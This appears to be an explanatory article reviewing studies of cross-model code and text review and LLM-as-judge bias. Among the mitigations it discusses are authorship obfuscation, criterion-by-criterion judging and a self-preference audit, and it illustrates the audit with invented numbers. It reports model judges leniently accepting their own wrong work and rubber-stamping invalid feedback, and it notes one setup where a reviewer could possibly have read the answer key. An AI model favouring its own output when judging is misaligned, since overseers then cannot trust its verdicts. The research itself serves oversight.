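A reviewer that fixes half of all wrong drafts and breaks 5% of correct ones would raise a writer's pass rate from 60% to 77%. The same reviewer would raise a 90% pass rate only to 90.5%, and would lower a 95% pass rate to about 93%.

A review improves the pass rate only if *f*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold is 1.5 for the weakest of these writers, 9 for the middle one and 19 for the strongest, so a strong writer needs a much more careful reviewer than a weak writer does. Similarly, a strong model loses accuracy if it defers too readily to a weaker one.

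### Claude and GPT review each other's programs

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured fixes and regressions on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, then each reviewed both models' drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a revised version, which was then checked with hidden tests.

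| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

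For Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts, *p* is 0.716, *b* is 5/83 (0.060), and *f* is 26/33 (0.788). The formula gives 0.716 × 0.940 + 0.284 × 0.788 = 0.897.

Both reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts led to statistically significant gains, and GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts led to a significant loss. But the difference between the two cross-model pairings, 89.7% against 82.8%, was not significant after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.14). The evidence that Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matters which model drafts and which reviews.

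GPT-5.5 also gained a lot from reviewing its own work. Its self-review added a net 15 correct programs, and Claude's review of the same drafts added a net 21. Xiang and colleagues report no test of that six-program difference. By their method, it would be significant only if every problem solved after GPT-5.5's self-review was also solved after Claude's review. Claude's advantage as a reviewer of these drafts could therefore be due to chance.

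### Why did the two directions differ?

Claude's drafts left little to fix, which partly explains the difference. If Claude had reviewed drafts as good as its own and still fixed 79% of the wrong ones and broken 6% of the correct ones, the pass rate would have risen from 91.4% to about 92.7%, a gain of about 1 point instead of 18. With the fix and break rates from GPT-5.5's self-review, the pass rate would have fallen to about 90.3%. A reviewer with the same fix and break rates can therefore help a weaker writer but make little difference to a stronger one, or even lower its pass rate.

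GPT-5.5 did worse than this with Claude's drafts. It made 12% of the correct ones wrong, compared with 7% of its own correct drafts, and fixed only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Claude also fixed 3 of those 10, so those problems may have been the hardest.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude makes small repairs as a reviewer, while GPT-5.5 tends to throw the draft away and start again. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program for finding medians with a new design that failed the tests. But in their table of cases, their main example of a small repair comes from GPT-5.5 reviewing its own draft, and a complete redesign by GPT-5.5 fixed one of Claude's wrong programs. They didn't count edits and rewrites, so their explanation is only a guess. One of Claude's fixes didn't change the program's logic and only removed formatting marks that had stopped the tests from reading the code.

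Extra working time may also explain some of the gains. GPT-5.5 spent an average of 38.5 seconds on each draft, or 67.9 seconds including its self-review, compared with 86.2 seconds for Claude's draft alone. Some of the apparent benefit of review may come from finishing work that Claude had already done in its first attempt.

A user with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the program and skip the review. Claude's unreviewed programs cost $0.23 per problem and passed 91.4% of the time, while GPT-5.5 drafts reviewed by Claude cost $0.44 and passed 89.7%. But these are short, self-contained programs, and a reviewer that could run the code might have done better. The experiment also tested only one pair of models, so it can't show how much the result depends on Claude being the stronger writer. According to Xiang and colleagues, Olausson and colleagues found in 2024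 that repairs helped most when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code, which suggests that ability matters.

### One hundred and fifty planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether different reviewers find different errors, using 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in fresh sessions, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them too. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

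| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One fresh session of Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| Two fresh sessions of Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One session of GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| The same two and one of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 of 150 (58.0%) |

After one review by Claude, a new Claude session found 8 more errors, while GPT-5.4 found 29 more. Claude followed by GPT-5.4 did better than two Claude reviews by 14 percentage points, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors.

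The mixed pair's advantage in the table may not come only from using different models. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces that had complete records. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not significant. After one GPT-5.4 review, a second might have helped almost as much as a Claude review.

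Using a different model does seem to have had some effect on which errors the reviews found. Of the planted errors that either of two fresh Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. This overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and less capable model. But a reviewer that finds few errors will also share few with another, so a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models have different strengths. By Song's overall measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than fresh sessions of Claude.

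Which model reviewed better also depended on the kind of work. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors it found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. With the same instructions, Claude scored 40.7% on code and GPT-5.4 scored 29.8%. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%. Song guesses that the author model understands its own code better, while a different model brings different expectations to a document. Song tested only ten pieces of each kind and ran no significance tests.

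A different reviewer can also introduce errors. Song classified about 9% of the cross-model reviewers' unmatched findings as gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords, and nobody checked it by hand.

### How far can these numbers be trusted?

Song worked alone and took the Claude reviews from earlier preprints that had not been peer reviewed. The records of those reviews don't include the model's raw output. Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song also excluded 14 cross-model sessions that had failed. No one has verified the remaining Claude records.

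The matching program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. It gave credit for shared keywords, but in the run behind the headline figures, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while the descriptions of the errors were in Korean. The program could also credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, so Song can't rule out that the model read the answers, though nothing in its reviews suggests that it did.

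The headline figures also come from Claude's best run, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0 to 42.7%. These ranges don't overlap, so the mixed pairs' advantage doesn't depend on which run is chosen, although it could still depend on GPT-5.4's ability or on the scoring.

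A check on an older collection of model mistakes was inconclusive. Reviews by two different models found 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two reviews by the model that wrote the answers, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2.

### Ten recent models and pairs of programs

Planted errors may be easier to find than the mistakes a capable model makes and overlooks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) used such mistakes. They had ten coding models work through requests from the histories of real Python projects. From each model, they took 109 solutions that it had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests, and paired each with a correct solution by the same model to the same request.

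Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 pieces of code, for a total of 21,800 reviews. The reviewer worked in a fresh environment, wasn't told who had written the code, and could write and run its own tests. It could accept the code, reject it or abstain.

Cuadron and Gupta measured the results with Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work accepted − 1.

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer that accepts everything scores 0, and so does one that rejects everything or tosses a coin.

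| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
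| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

Some reviews ended without a decision and count in neither column, so *J* can't always be worked out from the two percentages.

The three GPT models were strict reviewers and the other seven were lenient. GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of the wrong code but rejected about as large a share of the correct code, so its catch rate alone could misleadingly suggest that it was the best reviewer. Having the reviewers write tests didn't solve the problem. Nearly all their tests ran, but they failed the wrong program and passed its correct partner in at most 13% of pairs.

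Suppose 90% of a writer's programs are correct and these rates apply to them. A program that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts then has about a 91.5% chance of being correct, and one that it rejects still has about a 75% chance. A program that GPT-6 Astra accepts has only about a 90.3% chance.

This is far worse than the near-perfect ratings that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own patches in new conversations, probably because Cuadron and Gupta used only wrong programs that the author model had considered finished. The model had often run its own tests first, so the obvious failures were already gone. Their result therefore applies more to finding the mistakes left after a capable model has checked its work than to reviewing careless drafts.

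### A stricter reviewer isn't always a better one

Some reviewers still treated their own code more leniently, even though nothing identified its author. Each GPT reviewer accepted 68 to 82% of its own wrong programs, but only 37 to 52% of the other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. So having a model review its code in a new conversation doesn't always remove the leniency, perhaps because the code is still familiar to the model.

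For the GPT models, handing the code to a different reviewer would have caught more wrong programs but also blocked more correct ones. They were much stricter with other models' code than with their own, but not much better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. They rejected 14 to 34% of their own correct programs and 45 to 61% of other models'. That difference was 27 to 31 points for correct programs and 30 to 36 points for wrong ones, so their *J* was at most about 0.09 higher for other models' work than for their own.

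A reliable signal from outside did help the writers. In another part of the experiment, the models worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last, and completed an average of 51% of the chains. When they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair it, the average rose to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models. For the two models tested further, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the original message for three rounds. The message was based on the hidden tests, so the experiment doesn't show that an unreliable reviewer's objection would help as much.

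### Fourteen judges of feedback to students

Models are also lenient when they judge feedback on students' code. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by secondary-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, such as a suggestion that wouldn't work or a comment on code that the student hadn't written.

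Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the project's web page, says that high overall accuracy can hide that the judge is "essentially rubber-stamping everything". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, for a *J* of 0.37.

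Adding more judges didn't help much under majority vote, which caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback with 14 judges. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any feedback that at least four judges objected to, they caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and they tested only this one task.

### When both models make the same mistake

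A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most answers just by being right.

Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

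Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and approves the writer's answer if the two match. Suppose also that the reviewer correctly answers half of the questions the writer got wrong. If it picks at random among three wrong answers on the other half, it will approve about 17% of the writer's errors. If it picks the same wrong answer as the writer on 60% of that half, it will approve 30%. Two models can also be wrong on the same questions more often than chance would predict, which lowers the share of the writer's errors that the reviewer can correct.

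Song's results fit this pattern. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently, about 24 errors would have been found by both models and about 96 by at least one. Instead, both found 35 and at least one found 85. The second review therefore added fewer new errors than expected from an independent review. This doesn't necessarily mean that the two models think alike, since some planted errors may have been easier to see than others.

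Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than expected.

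According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. That measure adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each answer. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. They also studied how a judge's similarity to the model it judges can bias its verdict.

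Another possible explanation for the trend is that some questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct. Accurate models would then agree on the true answer, and the leaderboard would count them all as wrong. This could make the best models' errors look more alike than they are, though it seems unlikely to explain the whole trend.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are only part of the reason, because a vote also gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the majority vote didn't always match it.

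The most dangerous errors in a plan to move a firm's database may be the ones that seem natural to every model. If the writer and the reviewer both assume that the website will be offline during the copy, neither will check what happens to records the website adds during that time. Their agreement would make the plan look safer even though the error remains. Nobody has measured how often models share such assumptions in plans, which are open-ended rather than multiple-choice.

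### Ability, difference and a fresh start

The evidence for ability is the strongest of the three. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the better writer and the better reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' test, and GPT-5.4 was the most successful outside reviewer in Song's. But the evidence is still confounded, because in both cases the better reviewer was also a different model from the writer it helped.

A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at reviewing it, either. GPT-6 Astra completed more of Cuadron and Gupta's chains than all but two other models, but its verdicts as a reviewer were nearly worthless. Jain and colleagues likewise found that models that users ranked highly could be poor at catching bad feedback. A leaderboard can help rule out weak reviewers, but choosing a good one requires testing candidates on both correct and incorrect work.

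A different model may notice different errors and may be less biased towards the writer's approach. Song's overlaps give some support to the first possibility, and the leniency of Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT models towards their own code supports the second. Even if both effects are real, they may not make up for a weak reviewer.

A fresh session costs the least, but in Song's earlier comparison it had no clear advantage over a single review in the original conversation (an F1 of 28.6% against 27.1%), and the two found largely the same errors. The fresh session scored higher on critical errors (40% against 32%), but Song didn't test whether that difference was significant.

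Song's comparison may understate the benefit of a fresh session. The review prompt included the faulty text in a new user message even when the review took place in the original conversation. This may already have removed much of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when the work stayed in the model's own turn. Xiang and colleagues reported successful self-reviews by GPT-5.5 but didn't run the same reviews in the original conversation, so their results don't show how much a fresh session helped.

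A weaker model from another company may notice something that a capable model's database plan missed, such as the records that arrive during the copy. But most of the plan's steps are probably right, so the reviewer's changes have more chances to break a correct step than to fix a wrong one. The reviewer's objection may be useful even if its rewritten plan is not an improvement.

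## How can a check be set up so that authorship does not decide the verdict?

Hiding the authors' names and asking for a verdict in a new conversation remove the most obvious clues to authorship, but a judge can still favour its own style or conclusions. Editing the texts and judging them on separate criteria have each reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Testing the work, where possible, avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on who wrote it.

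### Disguising the author's style

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to stop judges from recognising their own answers. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered a multiple-choice question on each and gave a short reason. A judge then saw its own answer beside another model's and picked one. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one right answer, and focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

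In those cases, judges tended to pick the answers that they identified as their own (a correlation of 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five of their main judges picked their own wrong answers less often after the edit. These are the results for four further judges:

| Judge | Picked its own wrong answer | After two synonyms | Recognised its own answer | After two synonyms |
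|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The edit lowered the rate of wrong choices by 3 to 7 percentage points, so most of them remained. It doesn't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the edit and saw no difference in quality, and the same edits affected judges less when the edited answer wasn't their own.

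Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral improved the most even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers. Synonyms make the text less familiar to the judge by replacing words it was likely to choose with less likely ones, so familiarity could also explain the result.

Many of the wrong choices may have had nothing to do with authorship. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with three judges, replacing each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often than the replacements, while Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B picked their own less often.

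The edit can also make a judge less likely to choose its own right answers. Over all the questions, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. It fell most, by 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges that had favored their own wrong answers.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, but self-preference went up. Their explanation is that the judge could no longer go by style, so it picked the answer it agreed with. A model that failed to account for the website's new records when it wrote database plan X may miss the same mistake when it judges X, whoever's wording is used.

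Style still had some influence of its own. When the researchers attached a judge's own reasoning to the other model's correct choice, the three stronger judges became more likely to pick that choice.

In a coding test, a separate model changed the style of the judge's programs but not what they did. Two Llama judges each compared their own programs with those of six other writers. After the change, they chose the correct program over their own faulty one more often in 8 of the 12 pairings, and equally often in the other 4. Against GPT-4o's programs, for example, Llama 3.3-70B made the right choice 50% of the time, up from 39%.

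For two database plans, the nearest equivalent is to have a third model rewrite both in one format. This could plausibly work, but these experiments didn't test it, and someone has to check that the rewrites keep every step and warning.

### One criterion at a time

Yang and colleagues changed the question they asked the judge, without altering the texts. The judge had to choose between two answers on each of five criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three criteria won overall. The idea is that a familiar style is less likely to sway five separate choices than one general impression.

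They tried this on the four models with the strongest self-preference: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Gemma 3. The bias fell in all four, by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones.

Most of that average comes from one model, LongCat, whose score fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. This implies an average fall of only 10 to 19% for the other three, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The baseline is also unclear, because they describe it as grading each answer separately, but the starting scores come from their pairwise test.

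The method wasn't tested on models that mark themselves down, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we don't know whether it helps with them. A majority vote over five criteria can also favor a bad plan. A plan that loses customer records could lose on accuracy but still win 4–1 by doing better on relevance, depth, logic and clarity. A user can avoid this by treating a serious error as decisive.

Asking the judge to explain itself before it chooses sometimes raised self-preference slightly in the same experiment, so it is not a substitute. Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-14B showed no excess preference for its own wrong answers when it voted without reasoning first (−2.8 points), but it showed an excess of 18.4 points when it reasoned first. The first figure rests on only 28 questions and the second on 122, so the size of the change is uncertain.

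### Both orders, a new conversation and no authors

Showing each pair in both orders addresses only position bias, since a judge that likes its own style can pick its own answer in either position. Mahbub and Feng discard verdicts that change with the order, while Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. Discarding those verdicts probably removes many of the close cases, where a label is most likely to change the verdict. A user comparing two plans can treat a changed verdict as a tie.

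Pasting both plans into one message in a new conversation, as "Plan A" and "Plan B", should help with several other distortions, because neither plan is in the model's own turn, neither is labeled with its author, and the user hasn't taken a side. Khullar and colleagues' results support using a new conversation, and Shapira and colleagues' results support leaving out the user's opinion, but applying either to a choice between two plans is an inference.

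The user could also say that two outside consultants wrote the plans. This shared description shouldn't favour either plan, but leaving the authors out is simpler and avoids any associations the model has with "consultant".

A new conversation doesn't hide the writer's style, which may be why some of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers were still lenient towards their own code. The judge also can't see what the user said earlier. If the user said in the first conversation that the website can't go offline, the judge has to be told this too, or it may prefer a plan that takes the site offline. Telling the judge to be tough doesn't replace these steps, because this can also make a model reject good evidence.

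### Faults first, and tests where possible

A user can ask the model for specific faults in both plans, using the same question for each, before asking for a verdict. For each fault, the model should name the step, what would go wrong and how to check it. For example, "Step 3 copies the orders table while the website is still adding orders, so compare the row counts afterwards" is specific enough, unlike "the plan lacks robustness".

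Asking the judge to list specific faults before it gives a verdict may make the verdict fairer, but reasoning before a verdict has had mixed results, so this is uncertain. The more dependable benefit is that someone else can check the faults. If a model prefers its own plan because the rival plan "never backs up the database", the user can look for the backup step and ignore the verdict if the step is there. The method doesn't help with faults the judge fails to notice.

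When work can be tested, the test result can replace a reviewer's verdict. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models finished more of their work when they received a reliable message that the code had failed. Tests written by the reviewing models rarely distinguished good programs from bad ones, so the source of the test matters. An engineer could test each database plan by running it on a copy of the system and counting the records afterwards. Unless the trial run includes simulated website traffic, plan X will pass when it should fail.

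### Cross-model review in current products

GitHub and Microsoft both offer assistants in which a model from one company reviews the work of a model from another. GitHub Copilot CLI, a terminal coding assistant, has a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which uses a GPT model when Claude does the work. In May, GitHub (2026) added Claude reviewers for sessions run by GPT models.

According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the assistant passes its plan, code or tests to a reviewer, which can read the rest of the project but can't edit it. The reviewer sorts what it finds into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, proposes a fix for each, and ignores style. GitHub's *About custom agents* adds that such reviewers can run in a separate context window, outside the conversation that produced the work.

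In version 1.0.19 of the program, the reviewer's standing instructions refer to "the original author" without naming a model or company. Socket, a security company that displays the contents of software packages, shows the text. The assistant could still reveal the author when it hands over the work, and the reviewer could guess from the style. The reviewer also has instructions to play devil's advocate, so it may object to sound plans.

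A later version, also shown by Socket, tells the reviewer to leave the overall recommendation to the assistant. The model that wrote the plan therefore decides which objections to accept, so any leniency towards its own work could return. The user normally sees only the model's summary of the objections, but can ask to see them in full to judge them independently.

GitHub tested the arrangement on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On long tasks that involved three or more files, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a planned scheduler would start and then exit without running any jobs. GitHub didn't report a result for Sonnet with a second Sonnet session as its reviewer, so the gain could come from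 having any review at all, or from GPT-5.4's ability, rather than from having a different model review the work.

Microsoft's Researcher, which writes reports from the web and a company's documents, has a mode called Critique. Microsoft says GPT drafts the report and Claude then works on its structure, completeness and citations. Critique is the default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Microsoft's description of Critique doesn't mention whether Claude knows that GPT wrote the draft. A user who sees only the final version can't tell whether Claude's review introduced an error.

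*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, with a standard error of 1.9. The two products are different, so the result doesn't show how much Critique's review contributed.

A second mode, Model Council, gives the same question to GPT and Claude. Microsoft says the mode keeps both reports in full and adds a comparison. According to the trade publication Reworked, a third model judges the reports. That model has no report of its own to favour, although it could still favour one that resembles its own writing. The user can check its comparison against the two originals.

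### A small audit

A user who relies on one judge can measure how much authorship labels change its verdicts. This requires 50 pairs of proposals in which one proposal is known to be better. The proposals could be forecasts whose outcomes are now known or programs with reliable tests. They could also be plans, with an engineer planting a serious fault in one of two good ones, though planted faults may be easier to spot than a model's own oversights.

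Only one proposal in each pair, the target, will carry a label. The target should be the better proposal in 25 pairs and the worse one in the other 25. The judge should have written about half of the targets in each group of 25. Other models should have written the remaining targets and all the rival proposals.

The judge compares every pair under four conditions:

- no statement about the author;
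- "You wrote this proposal in an earlier session";
- "Another language model wrote this proposal";
- "I wrote this proposal".

With both orders, this takes 50 × 2 × 4 = 400 comparisons, each in a new conversation. For pair *i* and label *L*, let *s*ᵢ(*L*) be the share of the two orders in which the judge picks the target, so it is 0, ½ or 1. The shift due to the label is then

shift(*L*) = average over the 50 pairs of [*s*ᵢ(*L*) − *s*ᵢ(none)].

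The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Label on the target | Picked when better | Picked when worse | Picked overall | Shift | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 55% | – | 75% |
| The judge | 84% | 46% | 65% | +10 points | 69% |
| Another model | 74% | 26% | 50% | −5 points | 74% |
| The user | 86% | 50% | 68% | +13 points | 68% |

The last column averages the first percentage with 100% minus the second, because picking the worse target is a mistake. With the judge's own label, the average is (84 + 54)/2 = 69%.

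A shift could be chance if it is small relative to its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 50 differences between *s*ᵢ(*L*) and *s*ᵢ(none), divided by √50. If the judge's own label raises the score by ½ in 12 pairs, lowers it by ½ in 2 and leaves 36 unchanged, the average difference is +0.10, the standard deviation is about 0.25 and the standard error is about 0.035. The 95% interval is roughly +0.03 to +0.17, which excludes zero, so the label probably has an effect. If "another model" lowers the score by ½ in 7 pairs and raises it by ½ in 2, the interval is about −0.11 to +0.01, which includes zero, so the shift could be chance.

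In this example, the own label lowers the share of correct verdicts by 6 points, but the same calculation gives an interval from about −13 to +1. Fifty pairs are enough to detect a 10-point shift in the judge's choices, but may not be enough to show that its verdicts have become less accurate.

Any statement about who wrote a text might affect the judge, regardless of the author named. Comparing the results under two different labels removes any effect the labels share. Here the judge picks the target 15 points more often when the target is labelled as the judge's own work than when it is labelled as another model's. Running the unlabelled condition again, for another 100 comparisons, shows how much the verdicts vary when the prompt stays the same.

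The audit is less suited to measuring self-preference without labels, because only about a dozen of the worse targets are the judge's own. Comparing them with the other worse targets would reveal only a very large bias. A better test is to replace the judge's worse proposals with other models' proposals, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

The audit also keeps every proposal in the user's message, so it doesn't measure how lenient the judge is when it reviews its work in the original conversation. For the 25 or so targets that the judge actually wrote, the user can add a version with the target in an earlier assistant turn and the rival in the next message. The target always comes first in this version, so the right comparison is with the unlabelled runs in which it also came first.
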